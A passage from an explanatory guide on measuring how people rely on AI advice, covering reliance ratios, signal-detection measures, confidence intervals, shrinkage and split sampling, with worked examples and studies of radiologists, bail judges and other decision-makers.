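The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the operator does not distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. A negative c means the operator leans towards accepting the AI's advice, and a positive c towards rejecting it.

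| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (RAIR) | 87.5% | 50% | 87.5% |
| False-alarm rate (1 − RSR) | 75% | 10.7% | 25% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.48 | 1.24 | 1.82 |
| Bias (c) | −0.91 | 0.62 | −0.24 |

B is much better than A at recognising wrong advice, though their accuracy is identical. B loses points by being too reluctant to switch.

The model can also estimate what would happen if an operator became more or less willing to switch but no better at spotting errors. At the level of willingness that gives each operator the most correct answers, B would get about 169 cases right instead of 161, and A would still get about 161. The AI is right in 48 of the 76 disagreements, so someone who can barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones should usually accept its answer, as A does. To score higher, A needs to get better at recognising the AI's errors. Urging A to be more sceptical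 would probably lower A's score, although it could still be worthwhile if accepting wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice.

These estimates assume that the apparent soundness of right and wrong advice follows two bell curves of equal width, which a single test can't confirm. The formulas also fail if an operator accepts all or none of either kind of advice, because z is then infinite. Analysts often add half a case to each count to avoid this, but with few cases the adjustment can noticeably change the result. For comparing individual operators, the sum of RAIR and RSR is easier to explain and needs no such adjustment. The two methods can rank operators differently when someone accepts or rejects nearly everything, so a ranking that depends on the choice of method deserves little weight.

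*Beyond AI advice* also has a way to estimate the two rates for a group when people don't give an answer before seeing the advice. Suppose 60% of people get a case right without the AI and 80% get it right after seeing correct advice from it. The advice could have helped at most the other 40%, and it helped 20%, so the estimated hit rate is one half. A workplace that always shows the advice immediately could use this method by having some staff work without the advice. The method gives no ratio for any individual, because nobody answers the same case both with and without the advice.

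### When people agree more but discriminate no better

In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the share of correct decisions. They did not collect people's answers before showing them the advice, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated, but the results do show how often people followed right advice and overrode wrong advice. Each of the four groups had 60 people, and each person judged 16 cars.

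| What people saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Sum | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall assessment only | 67.8% | 43.8% | 1.12 | 61.8% |
| Plus separate assessments of photographs and specifications | 72.1% | 36.3% | 1.08 | 63.1% |
| Overall assessment with an explanation | 71.8% | 40.0% | 1.12 | 63.9% |
| All three assessments, each with an explanation | 77.4% | 35.4% | 1.13 | 66.9% |

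Between the first and last rows, people followed right advice 9.6 percentage points more often and overrode wrong advice 8.4 points less often, which is close to what would happen if they had simply agreed with the AI more. The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so even if overriding of wrong advice had also fallen by 9.6 points, accuracy would have risen by 4.8 points, compared with the actual rise of 5.1.

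The same change in behaviour would help much less with a less accurate AI. If the AI had been right on half of the cars, accuracy would have risen by only 0.6 points, and if it had been right on 40% of them, accuracy would have fallen by 1.2 points. An employer who adopted the fullest display because of its 66.9% accuracy would be assuming that the AI will remain accurate.

Only the differences in following correct advice were statistically significant, so the experiment can't establish that the fuller displays made people worse at catching errors. There is also no sign that the displays made people better at it.

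The sums in this table are harder to interpret than those from a two-stage test because they include cases where the person would have agreed with the AI anyway. Someone who ignored the AI and was right 60% of the time would appear to follow 60% of the right advice and override 60% of the wrong advice, for a sum of 1.2. Part of the excess over 1 therefore comes from people's own knowledge of cars, so its size doesn't measure how well they judged the advice. Differences between the rows are still informative, because random assignment should have made the groups about equally knowledgeable.

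### Measuring the AI's influence on clinicians

Some researchers want to measure how much the AI changed people's judgement, including in cases where they already agreed with it. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed four studies in which more than 300 clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's support and then gave a final diagnosis. In two of the studies, on knee MRI scans and spinal X-rays, the clinicians' final level of agreement with the AI was almost the same.

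| | MRI | X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 12 | 7 |
| Final agreement with the AI | 71% | 72% |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 6.94 | 0.20 |
| Automation bias | 0.02 | 0.19 |

The influence index is the change in agreement with the AI between the first and final diagnoses, after correcting for agreement expected by chance. The X-ray group moved towards the AI's diagnoses and the MRI group hardly moved, which the agreement rates alone would not have shown. The X-ray figures are only a rough indication because they come from seven clinicians reading 12 images each.

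The two bias measures are odds ratios calculated from the same four outcomes as RAIR and RSR. Automation bias compares the odds of giving in to wrong advice with the odds of resisting it, and self-anchoring bias compares the odds of rejecting right advice with the odds of accepting it. A value above 1 means the error is more common than the corresponding success. In the 200-case example, automation bias is about 3.2 for Operator A and 0.1 for Operator B.

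Campagner and colleagues prefer these measures partly because they use every case in the test and so should be less uncertain than RSR, which uses only the chances to resist. That advantage is doubtful. Operator A gave in 21 times and resisted 7 times, and hundreds more cases in which A and the AI agreed would add no evidence about how A responds to wrong advice. RAIR and RSR are also easier to explain to the people being assessed.

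Campagner and colleagues do include agreement cases in a more meaningful way in their single score for appropriate reliance. It is the share of all cases that meet one of these conditions:

- The operator took up right advice or resisted wrong advice.
- The operator and the AI were both wrong at first, and the operator then found the right answer.
- Both were right, and the operator became more confident.
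- Both were wrong, and the operator kept the answer but became less confident.

The last two conditions cover an effect that RAIR and RSR don't measure. An operator who shares the AI's mistake but becomes less sure of it might ask a colleague for a second opinion. However, the score penalises people who were certain to begin with. A clinician who gives a correct diagnosis with the highest confidence rating can't become more confident when the AI agrees, so the case doesn't count as appropriate reliance.

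This may help explain a puzzling result in the X-ray study. The odds of a wrong diagnosis were half as high after the AI's support as before it, yet "appropriate influence", which compares the single score with what chance would produce, was −0.22. This means clinicians relied on the AI less appropriately than chance would predict. Changes in confidence are worth recording, but an employer should report them separately from the counts of right and wrong decisions.

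A high self-anchoring score can look like stubbornness even when people have little reason to switch to the AI's answer. The radiologists in the MRI study scored 6.94, but they were right 79% of the time alone and the AI was right 80% of the time. Because the task was yes-or-no, the AI was right in barely more than half of their disagreements. A radiologist who couldn't tell which disagreements those were would have lost almost no accuracy by always keeping their own answer.

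### Judging decisions by what the operator could have known

RAIR and RSR classify each decision after the right answer is known, and Guo and colleagues object that this penalises decisions that were reasonable when people made them. In the 200-case test, an operator who cannot tell when the AI is wrong should follow it on all 76 disagreements, since it is right in 48 of them, but would then have an RSR of zero. They also object that the usual definition treats all errors of reliance alike. Following wrong advice is a much smaller lapse when the operator and the AI were about equally likely to be right than when the operator was far more likely to be right.

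Their alternative compares people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and knows how likely each answer is to be right. The baseline is the score from always using the person's answer or always using the AI's, whichever is more accurate overall. The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score from choosing case by case. The difference between the two scores is the most that good judgement could add. A person over-relies on the AI if they side with it in more disagreements than the ideal decision-maker would, and under-relies if they side with it in fewer.

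The operator's shortfall from the benchmark has two parts, as in the earlier example of the operator who was right 60% of the time alone. The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the best score someone could get by siding with the AI as often as the operator does. The discrimination loss is the rest of the shortfall. For the three operators, the baseline is 160, and the benchmark would be 188 if the clues were good enough to settle every disagreement.

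| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which the operator sided with the AI | 63 | 27 | 49 |
| Best score when siding with the AI that often | 173 | 167 | 187 |
| Actual score | 161 | 161 | 175 |
| Reliance loss | 15 | 21 | 1 |
| Discrimination loss | 12 | 6 | 12 |

The discrimination loss does not measure how well someone tells right advice from wrong. A and C both lose 12 points, although C is far better at this. A's loss is no larger because A sides with the AI so often that few disagreements are left to get wrong.

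Whether A over-relied or under-relied also depends on the clues. The ideal decision-maker would side with the AI 48 times with perfect clues and all 76 times with no clues, so A's 63 is over-reliance in the first case and under-reliance in the second. The truth must lie between these extremes, because C's 175 is too far above 160 to be luck, so at least some errors were recognisable. When everyone sees the same cases, the best operators' results give a minimum for what the others could have known.

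Guo and colleagues estimate the benchmark in two ways. The first treats every combination of case and answers in the data as unique, which in effect gives the ideal decision-maker the answers and so produces an upper limit. The second groups similar cases and tells the ideal decision-maker only how often people and the AI are right within each group, which produces a lower limit. They illustrate the method with a hypothetical experiment of 4,000 decisions. One person's 200-case test would rarely provide enough data for the second estimate, and the first relies on hindsight as much as RSR does.

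For groups, the method can change the interpretation of an experiment. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The researchers suspected that the AI's explanations hadn't helped because they made people over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues found that people sided with the AI too often, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the lost performance came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions, so lowering people's general trust in it would have addressed the smaller problem.

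They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on fake hotel reviews, in which people did worse than the AI would have done alone. The AI was so much more accurate than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker could barely improve on following it every time. Even a good training programme would probably appear to fail if tested on those cases. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Giving a first answer before seeing the AI's reduced the reliance loss but slightly increased the discrimination loss. The original researchers had found no clear difference in accuracy between the two formats.

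The decision-theoretic method is therefore better for comparing displays or training programmes across many people, and for checking beforehand that good judgement can affect the results of a test. It also works when some mistakes are worse than others, because the score can weight each kind separately. It works less well when operators can give an answer between their own and the AI's, such as a price or a probability, because it assumes they choose one or the other.

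RAIR and RSR are better for assessing individuals who have all taken the same test, and for showing an operator which decisions went wrong. Before treating a low RSR as a personal failing, the tester can ask experts who don't know the answers to look for signs of error in the AI's outputs. Suppose they find such signs in 7 of the 28 wrong outputs that Operator A had a chance to resist. If A followed 6 of those 7, A missed 6 errors that a trained person could catch. If those 7 are the ones A resisted, the experts saw no signs of error in any of the 21 wrong outputs that A followed.

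## Separating real differences between operators from chance

Operator A had 28 chances to resist a wrong output in the 200-case test and resisted 7 times, for an RSR of 0.25. On another 200 cases of the same kind, A could easily resist 5 or 10 times with no change in how A relies on the AI. Before comparing operators, a tester needs to know how far each ratio could vary by chance.

### The margin of error

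A 95% confidence interval is a range around a measured rate. If testers calculated such a range after every test, about 95% of the ranges would contain the operator's long-run rate, which is the rate the operator would show over an endless supply of similar cases. Wilson's method works well even for small counts. For *k* successes in *n* chances:

middle = (*k* + 1.92) ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

margin = 1.96 × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + 0.96) ÷ (*n* + 3.84)

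For A's 7 out of 28, the middle is 8.92 ÷ 31.84 = 0.28 and the margin is 1.96 × √6.21 ÷ 31.84 = 0.15, so the interval runs from 0.13 to 0.43.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.88 (0.75 to 0.94) | 0.50 (0.36 to 0.64) | 0.88 (0.75 to 0.94) |
| RSR | 0.25 (0.13 to 0.43) | 0.89 (0.73 to 0.96) | 0.75 (0.57 to 0.87) |
| Sum | 1.13 (0.94 to 1.31) | 1.39 (1.21 to 1.57) | 1.63 (1.44 to 1.81) |

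The margin for the sum is approximately 1.96 × √(RAIR(1 − RAIR)/48 + RSR(1 − RSR)/28), where 48 and 28 are the numbers of cases used to calculate RAIR and RSR.

A clearly gives in to wrong advice more often than B or C. But A's range for the sum includes 1, so 200 cases are not enough to establish that A can tell right advice from wrong at all. C's sum is 0.23 higher than B's, and the margin on that difference is about 0.26, so C may not really be the better judge of advice. (Two ranges can overlap a little even when the difference is real, which is why the tester should calculate a margin for the difference itself.)

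Halving the margin takes a test with four times as many cases, so A would need to take an 800-case test to narrow the range to between 0.18 and 0.34.

Short tests rank people very unreliably. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, a 20-case test contains four wrong outputs, and an operator who is right 70% of the time alone gets about three chances to resist one. The range for RSR is 0.44 to 1.00 for someone who resists all three and 0 to 0.56 for someone who resists none. The ranges overlap even though these are the most extreme results possible. If 16 operators all had a long-run RSR of 0.5, about two of them would resist all three wrong outputs and about two would resist none.

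The best and worst scores in a team are especially misleading. If 20 operators all have a long-run RSR of 0.60 and each gets 28 chances, the highest scorer will typically get about 0.77 and the lowest about 0.43 by chance alone. The same caution applies to published ranges. Introzzi, in *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how far 82 people fell short of the ideal use of an adviser's answers. The shortfall ranged from −0.04 (slightly more influence than ideal) to 0.43. Some of that spread is surely real, but the people at both ends probably also had unusual luck.

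### Shrinking individual scores toward the average

An extreme score is probably partly due to luck, so a better estimate of the operator's long-run rate lies closer to the group average. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. One version, empirical Bayes, uses the group's results to calculate how far to move each score. Suppose 20 operators, including A, B and C, each had 28 chances to resist a wrong output.

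1. Calculate the average RSR. Here it is 0.60.
2. Calculate the variance of the scores, which is the average squared distance from that average. Suppose it is 0.0225.
3. Work out how much variance chance alone would produce: 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 28 = 0.0086.
4. Subtract to find the variance that reflects real differences: 0.0225 − 0.0086 = 0.0139. This is 62% of the total.
5. Keep 62% of each operator's distance from the average. A scored 0.35 below it, so A's new estimate is 0.22 below it, or 0.38. B's estimate falls from 0.89 to 0.78, and C's falls from 0.75 to 0.69.

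If step 4 gives zero or less, the scores vary no more than expected by chance, so the test provides no evidence that the operators differ.

The adjustment is much stronger for a short test. If these operators had three opportunities each to resist, chance would add a variance of 0.08, and only 15% of the spread in scores would reflect real differences between them. The adjustment would raise the score of an operator who resisted nothing from 0 to 0.51 and lower the score of one who resisted everything from 1 to 0.66.

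Shrinkage can also reverse a ranking when people have had different numbers of chances. An operator who resisted 3 out of 3 has a higher raw score than one who resisted 24 out of 28, but after shrinkage their estimates are 0.66 and 0.76, because a score based on more chances shrinks less.

The method reduces error across the group as a whole, but it will be wrong about some individuals. If A really resists only a quarter of wrong outputs, for example, the estimate of 0.38 is too high. The estimate of real variance is also unreliable in a team of five or six. The average has to come from comparable people, because pulling a trainee's score toward the average for senior staff would make the trainee look better without justification.

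### Measuring skill and benefit on different cases

Chance alone can make each operator's accuracy without the AI appear related to their improvement with it. A manager who compares the two to see whether weaker operators gain more from the AI could therefore reach the wrong conclusion.

In this example, two operators would each get 70% of cases right alone in the long run and 80% with the AI, so each really gains 10 points. They each judge two sets of cases without the AI and a third set with it. One operator is lucky on the first set and the other is unlucky. In the table, both have average luck on the other two sets.

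| | Lucky operator | Unlucky operator |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the AI, first set | 80% | 60% |
| Right without the AI, second set | 70% | 70% |
| Right with the AI, third set | 80% | 80% |
| Apparent gain, measured from the first set | 0 points | 20 points |
| Apparent gain, measured from the second set | 10 points | 10 points |

An operator who does badly on one set of cases through bad luck tends to return to normal on the next, an effect called regression to the mean. If a manager uses the first set both to decide who is weak and to calculate the gain from using the AI, this effect can make the AI seem to help only the weaker operator. Split sampling avoids the mistake by using one set to judge skill and another to calculate the gain.

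The algebra shows why the false link appears every time. Let *u* be a person's measured error without the AI, made up of their true error *u*\* and a chance part *e*. Let *a* be their measured error with the AI and *a*\* their true error with it. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together, and for skill and benefit it is:

Cov(*u* − *a*, *u*) = Cov(*u*\* − *a*\*, *u*\*) + Var(*e*)

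The first term on the right is the real relationship. The second is the variance of the chance part, which is always positive, so people who make more errors when working alone appear to benefit more. When *u* comes from different cases on each side, the chance parts are unrelated and the second term disappears.

A two-stage test has the same weakness, because the first answer determines both the operator's apparent skill and how much they can improve. To address this, the tester can measure first-answer accuracy on the odd-numbered cases and improvement on the even-numbered ones, then swap the halves and average the two results.

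Even after splitting, chance adds noise to the skill scores, which makes a real link look weaker than it is. Analysts correct for this by dividing the slope of the link by the share of the variance in skill scores that reflects real differences, calculated as in step 4 above.

Two measures can also correlate because of how they are calculated. Introzzi found a correlation of −0.76 between how close people came to the ideal use of advice and how much they discounted it. The first index is 1 minus the size of the gap between ideal and actual influence, and the second is the gap itself, so a strong negative correlation is almost guaranteed among people who mostly give advice too little weight.

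### Radiologists using the same AI

In an experiment that used both methods, 140 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients and estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, of each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung or a fracture. For half of their readings, they all saw probabilities from the same AI model. The researchers took the average estimate of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer and defined the AI's benefit as the number of points by which it reduced a radiologist's average error.

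In one part of the experiment, 107 radiologists each read 60 patients' X-rays, 30 with the AI and 30 without. In the other, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients' X-rays both with and without it, over four sessions two weeks apart. Radiologists drew their patients at random, so the AI's outputs were equally reliable on average, but most radiologists saw different sets of patients.

Even after shrinkage, the AI's effects ranged from a 1.3-point increase in a radiologist's average error to a 1.4-point reduction. Without the AI, radiologists' average errors across all findings ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The effects look small partly because they average over many rare findings, which nearly everyone correctly rules out. When radiologists judged only whether an X-ray was abnormal, the effects ranged from an 8.9-point increase in error to a 5.6-point reduction.

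The researchers then tried to predict who would benefit, using 136 radiologists' years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools. None of the three predicted the benefit, either separately or together. When the researchers combined them in a statistical model, the radiologists predicted to benefit less gained 0.09 points and those predicted to benefit more gained 0.07.

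These results don't rule out a modest effect of experience, since each of those averages had a margin of about 0.3 points. But they leave little room for a strong one. A perfect predictor would have separated radiologists who gained an average of 0.47 points from radiologists who lost 0.36. (The researchers got those two figures by sorting people according to their measured benefit, so the gap between them is a ceiling and not a test of whether people differ.)

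Radiologists' skill also did not predict how much they benefited from the AI when the researchers used split sampling, which measures skill and benefit on separate cases. When they deliberately used the same cases for both, each additional point of error without the AI seemed to add about 0.3 points of benefit, and the result was highly statistically significant. An analyst relying on this result would have advised the hospital to give the AI to its weakest readers. Radiologists who were more accurate alone generally remained more accurate with the AI.

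The size of the AI's error mattered much more than these characteristics. When its estimate was within 20 points of the experts' average, the AI reduced radiologists' errors by 0.7 points. When it was more than 80 points off, which was very rare, the AI increased their errors by 16.8 points.

The experiment measured changes in accuracy, not reliance, so it can't show whether a radiologist who gained nothing had ignored the AI or followed it indiscriminately. Still, its results don't support employers giving out AI tools by seniority or specialty. The researchers recommend measuring each radiologist's response directly, on cases that resemble the hospital's own.

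### Judges who override an algorithm

Real decisions are harder to analyse than experiments because some outcomes are missing. In bail cases, researchers can see whether a defendant misses a court date or gets arrested again only if the judge releases that defendant. The finding that 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it therefore depends on filling in the missing outcomes. Angelova and colleagues did this in four steps, using records of 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges.

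1. **Compare at the same release rate.** A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the researchers compared the misconduct among them with what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.
2. **Use other judges to fill the gap.** The judge had detained some of the people whom the algorithm would have released. But the court assigned cases almost at random among judges working similar shifts, so all the judges saw similar defendants, and some released nearly everyone with a low score. Suppose judges who release 80% of a low-score group see 12% misconduct among those they release, and judges who release 90% see 13%. Extending the line to a 100% release rate suggests 14% for the whole group.
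3. **Repeat for different score limits.** This produces an estimate of the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate in the data. It was 13.8% for everyone the algorithm recommended releasing, and 14.7% for all defendants.
4. **Count the judges on each side, allowing for luck.** Some judges heard few cases, and their raw results were very noisy. The researchers used a method related to shrinkage to estimate the true share of judges who did worse than the algorithm.

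The result depends mainly on the random assignment. Without it, the researchers could only have assumed the best or the worst about every detained defendant, and the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. The exact line in step 2 makes little difference. When they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the most favourable outcomes for the judges beyond that point, at least 87% still did worse.

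The estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. The estimate that 69% would have done better by releasing people at random is less certain. Its margin of error is about 28 points, so the true figure could be well under half. The evidence that the judges did badly on average is firmer. The misconduct rate among the defendants they released was 15.9%, and the researchers estimate that it would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone.

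Bail judges are unlikely to have made the bad overrides for reasons other than preventing misconduct, because the law in this city allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct. The researchers also repeated the analysis with more weight on serious offences, in case judges cared most about those, and found that 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

Angelova and colleagues say that even with hundreds of cases per judge, most individual estimates are too imprecise to identify who is good. For later comparisons they divided the judges into "high-skill" and "low-skill" groups, counting a judge as low-skill only if the probability of doing worse than the algorithm was at least 90%. A judge with an 85% chance of doing worse would count as high-skill. This grouping is acceptable for comparing group averages, but it would be a poor basis for telling a particular judge to override the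 algorithm more often.

They also tested whether eight characteristics, including years of experience and how often the judge overrode the algorithm, predicted performance. Only a background in law enforcement was significantly related to performance, with former police officers 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. If none of the eight mattered and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in three chance of at least one significant result, so the police finding needs to be confirmed with data from another court.

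### Whether reliance is stable over time

A precise measurement is of limited use if people behave differently the following month. The bail study offers some of the best evidence from real work that differences between people last. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and found that performance in the two halves had a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. Judges who were predicted from their earlier cases to do 1 percentage point worse than the algorithm did 0.69 points worse on average in their later cases. These figures measure how good the judges' overrides were, not how often they made them.

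Some judges' release rates also changed in the short term. According to the NBER summary, after a lower-performing judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, that judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points in the following work periods. Higher-performing judges showed no such drop. Testing a lower-performing judge during one of those periods would have given a false picture of the judge's usual practice.

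Much of the evidence on reliance itself covers minutes rather than months. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) had people spend 20 minutes choosing medicines for fictional aliens, with each choice set as a logic puzzle. They used seeded errors, or "probe questions", to sort participants into a half that over-relied more and a half that over-relied less. Two probes placed 92% of the 147 participants in the correct half.

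The researchers checked the sorting against over-reliance in the first ten minutes, which included the two probes. People needed about six minutes to reach the second probe, on the seventh question, so in ten minutes they probably saw only about half a dozen recommendations that were wrong or second-best. The probes therefore made up a large part of the score they were supposed to predict, which makes the result weak evidence against the calculation that three chances are too few to rank anyone.

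The second experiment is a fairer test because it classified people before measuring how they performed. Swaroop and colleagues sorted 526 people using two seeded errors as probes. Among those who then continued with a random mix of AI assistance, the people classed as over-reliers scored 10 points below the AI's own accuracy, and the rest scored 9 points above it. Part of this gap may reflect skill at the puzzles. Two seeded errors can therefore separate groups that will perform differently over the next 15 minutes, but they are too few to judge one person.

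*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) used the same kind of puzzle and compared people's over-reliance in the first and last ten minutes of a session. The two were linked much more strongly than chance would produce. But the strength of the link implies that only a little over two thirds of people stayed in the same half of the group, either the more or the less over-reliant, compared with 50% by chance.

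Working conditions may also matter. In another experiment in that paper, people worked in four five-minute blocks, some with a visible countdown and some without. Over-reliance in the first block predicted later over-reliance only if the first block had a countdown. The comparison without a countdown in the first block included only 41 people, so the lack of a link could be due to chance. Even so, a tester would be wise to give operators about as much time per case as they have in their real work.

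The closest evidence over longer periods comes from other kinds of task. *Cognitive chicken or the emotional egg?* reports that people's scores on decision-making tasks usually correlate moderately to strongly with their scores on the same tasks days, months or years later. Few if any of those correlations exceed 0.75, the acceptable level for clinical measures under one set of guidelines. Some tasks can't be repeated once people have learned the trick, and operators may likewise remember a seeded error.

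People can also change in the same direction over time. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports a four-week trial of a system that partly automates driving. Two groups were more likely to be distracted or take their hands off the wheel while using the system later in the trial than earlier. A third group did so at a high rate throughout. An early measurement would therefore have shown larger differences between the groups than a later one. Supervising a car differs from judging advice, but the same could happen with operators new to an AI system.

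An employer can check stability by giving the same operators two matched tests a few weeks apart. In the shrinkage example, only 62% of the variance was real, so chance would limit the correlation between the two tests to about 0.62 even if the operators hadn't changed. If the observed correlation were 0.50, dividing it by 0.62 to correct for chance would give about 0.81, which would suggest that the operators had changed fairly little. A correlation of 0.75 for unchanged operators would require about 52 chances to resist a wrong output in each test, or roughly 370 cases with an AI that is right 80% of the time.

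Even a real difference between operators on one task may not hold on another. In an experiment where 240 people used an AI for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, people who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate of the AI's accuracy began the next with an estimate only 3 to 4 points higher. Swaroop and colleagues expect over-reliance to vary with the task and perhaps the day, and recommend measuring it again whenever someone starts a new task. An operator who accepts too many wrong outputs when checking invoices may not do so when reviewing contracts, so the employer would have to test both.

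## Reasons in the person: skill, self-knowledge and effort

An operator who can't tell when an AI is wrong should follow it only if it is right more often than they are. But operators have to rely on their own estimate of how often they are right. Someone who is right 60% of the time but believes they are right 90% of the time will reject advice that is right 80% of the time, which would be sensible if their belief were true.

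Self-calibration is how closely a person's confidence in their own answers matches how often those answers are right. Good self-calibration can improve an operator's choices even if they know nothing about where the AI goes wrong. Suppose three operators each answer 100 yes-or-no cases they find easy and 100 they find hard. Each is right on 95% of the easy cases and 55% of the hard ones. The AI is right on 80% of both kinds, and its mistakes are independent of theirs. One operator knows which cases they find hard, one feels sure of every answer, and one doubts every answer.

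| | Knows which cases are hard | Sure of every answer | Doubts every answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a disagreement | Follows the AI on hard cases only | Never follows the AI | Always follows the AI |
| RAIR | 36/40 = 0.90 | 0/40 = 0 | 40/40 = 1 |
| RSR | 19/30 = 0.63 | 30/30 = 1 | 0/30 = 0 |
| Sum | 1.53 | 1 | 1 |
| Final answers right | 175 (87.5%) | 150 (75%) | 160 (80%) |

The sum of 1.53 comes entirely from the operator's knowledge of their own errors, though a tester could mistake it for skill at spotting the AI's errors. To tell the two apart, the tester can compare only cases where the operator was equally confident in their first answer. If the operator still accepts right advice more often than wrong advice in those cases, they are picking up something about the AI's answers.

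### Judging ages from photographs

In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024, published in *Management Science* in 2026), Caplin, Deming and colleagues tested how skill and self-calibration act together. They showed 732 people 160 photographs and asked for the probability that the person in each was over 21. An AI helped 493 of them on half of the photographs, and the other 239 always worked alone. The researchers told these 493 that the AI was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the best, without giving a figure. It did better than about 94% of people working alone.

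The researchers measured skill as the share of photographs a person put on the right side of 50%. They measured calibration as the gap between average confidence and that share, so someone who is 75% confident on average and right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated by this measure. They took both measurements from photographs that people judged without AI help and measured the AI's benefit on the other photographs, a form of split sampling.

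People working alone got 65.5% of the photographs right, and AI help raised this by 6.9 percentage points on average. The table shows the gains the researchers' statistical model implies for people one standard deviation (a typical distance) above or below average on each trait.

| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Low skill | 7.0 points | 9.7 points |
| High skill | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |

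Low-skilled people who knew their skill was low gained the most from the AI's help. More confident people lost more on photographs where the AI was right, and less confident people lost more where it was wrong. The three operators in the example would show the same pattern. With the AI's help, 68% of people still did worse than they would have by copying the AI's answer every time.

Skill and calibration are related, so imprecise measurement of skill could make calibration look important when it isn't. Caplin and colleagues found that calibration made almost no difference to people who never had the AI, which counts against this explanation.

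Modesty, rather than self-knowledge, may have helped, and this is harder to rule out. About 80% of participants were overconfident, and across the whole group, confidence exceeded accuracy by an average of 10.6 points. When two overconfident people are equally accurate, the less confident one is better calibrated. Since the AI was better than nearly everyone, less confident people would have gained just by deferring to it more. An experiment with an AI worse than most participants would help separate the two explanations, because modest people would then lose by deferring and well-calibrated people would not.

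### Radiologists' skill and calibration

Trained professionals show a similar pattern, but the evidence is weaker. In the chest X-ray experiment described earlier, skill alone did not predict which radiologists benefited from the AI. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed that experiment's public data, this time including all 227 radiologists and measuring calibration as well as skill. Martin also worked on the photograph experiment.

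This time a radiologist's answer counted as right if it fell on the same side of 50% as the experts' average. The radiologists were right 90.1% of the time without the AI and 90.6% with it, a gain of 0.52 percentage points. The table shows how much that gain changed for each standard deviation of skill or calibration. The p-value is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if there were none. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

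| Radiologists and measures included | Skill | Calibration | p-value for calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 227, skill only | −0.34 | | |
| All 227, calibration only | | −0.01 | 0.96 |
| All 227, both together | −0.69 | +0.49 | 0.03 |
| 159 who read different patients' X-rays with and without the AI | −0.75 | +0.48 | 0.17 |
| 33 who read the same X-rays with and without the AI, in separate sessions | −0.41 | +0.15 | 0.30 |
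| 35 who saw the AI's answers on a second look at the same X-rays | −0.70 | +0.81 | 0.01 |
| 140 on a list meant to match the earlier analysis | −0.43 | +0.34 | 0.25 |

Calibration alone didn't predict how much radiologists gained from AI. Radiologists with better calibration gained more and those with greater skill gained less, but the two traits tended to occur together (the figures imply a correlation of about 0.7), so their effects cancelled out. An employer therefore couldn't use a calibration score alone to identify who will benefit. Among equally skilled radiologists, calibration one standard deviation higher went with an extra gain of about half a point, or roughly one more correct finding for every 13 or 14 patients.

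The link with calibration has the same direction in every group, and a smaller group can lose statistical significance because of its size alone. But the link is strongest among the 35 radiologists who saw the AI's answers on a second look, and well-calibrated people may make better use of a second look. It is weakest among the 33 who read the same X-rays in separate sessions, which is a cleaner comparison. The link also loses significance under another common measure of calibration, which compares the probabilities a radiologist gives with how often the finding is present. Martin didn't preregister the analysis (commit to its details in advance), so the significant result for the whole group could partly reflect the choice of measure.

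An employer can look for miscalibration by comparing an operator's average confidence in first answers with the share of those answers that were right. In a 200-case test, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 6 percentage points. An overconfident operator would have a low RAIR and a high RSR, and would reject right advice mostly when confident in a wrong first answer. An underconfident operator would give up right answers for wrong advice.

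An operator who distrusts the AI would also have a low RAIR. Cases where the operator felt unsure can help separate distrust from overconfidence, because an overconfident person should take advice in those cases, while someone who distrusts the AI may still refuse it. Bad luck on the first answers can also make someone look overconfident, so the tester should use split sampling here too.

### Tutors who were no better at the task

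Experience might make people less willing to take advice without making them better at the task. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 people recruited online. Both groups judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, which under the guidelines meant praising specific effort rather than ability. Each person judged 20 responses without AI and 80 with advice from GPT-4, some of it with explanations. The AI was right on 80% of the responses. The table averages the results for the different forms of advice.

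| | Tutors | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Right with the AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Wrong answers where the AI was right, without its advice | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Wrong answers where the AI was right, with its advice | 18.1% | 10.8% |
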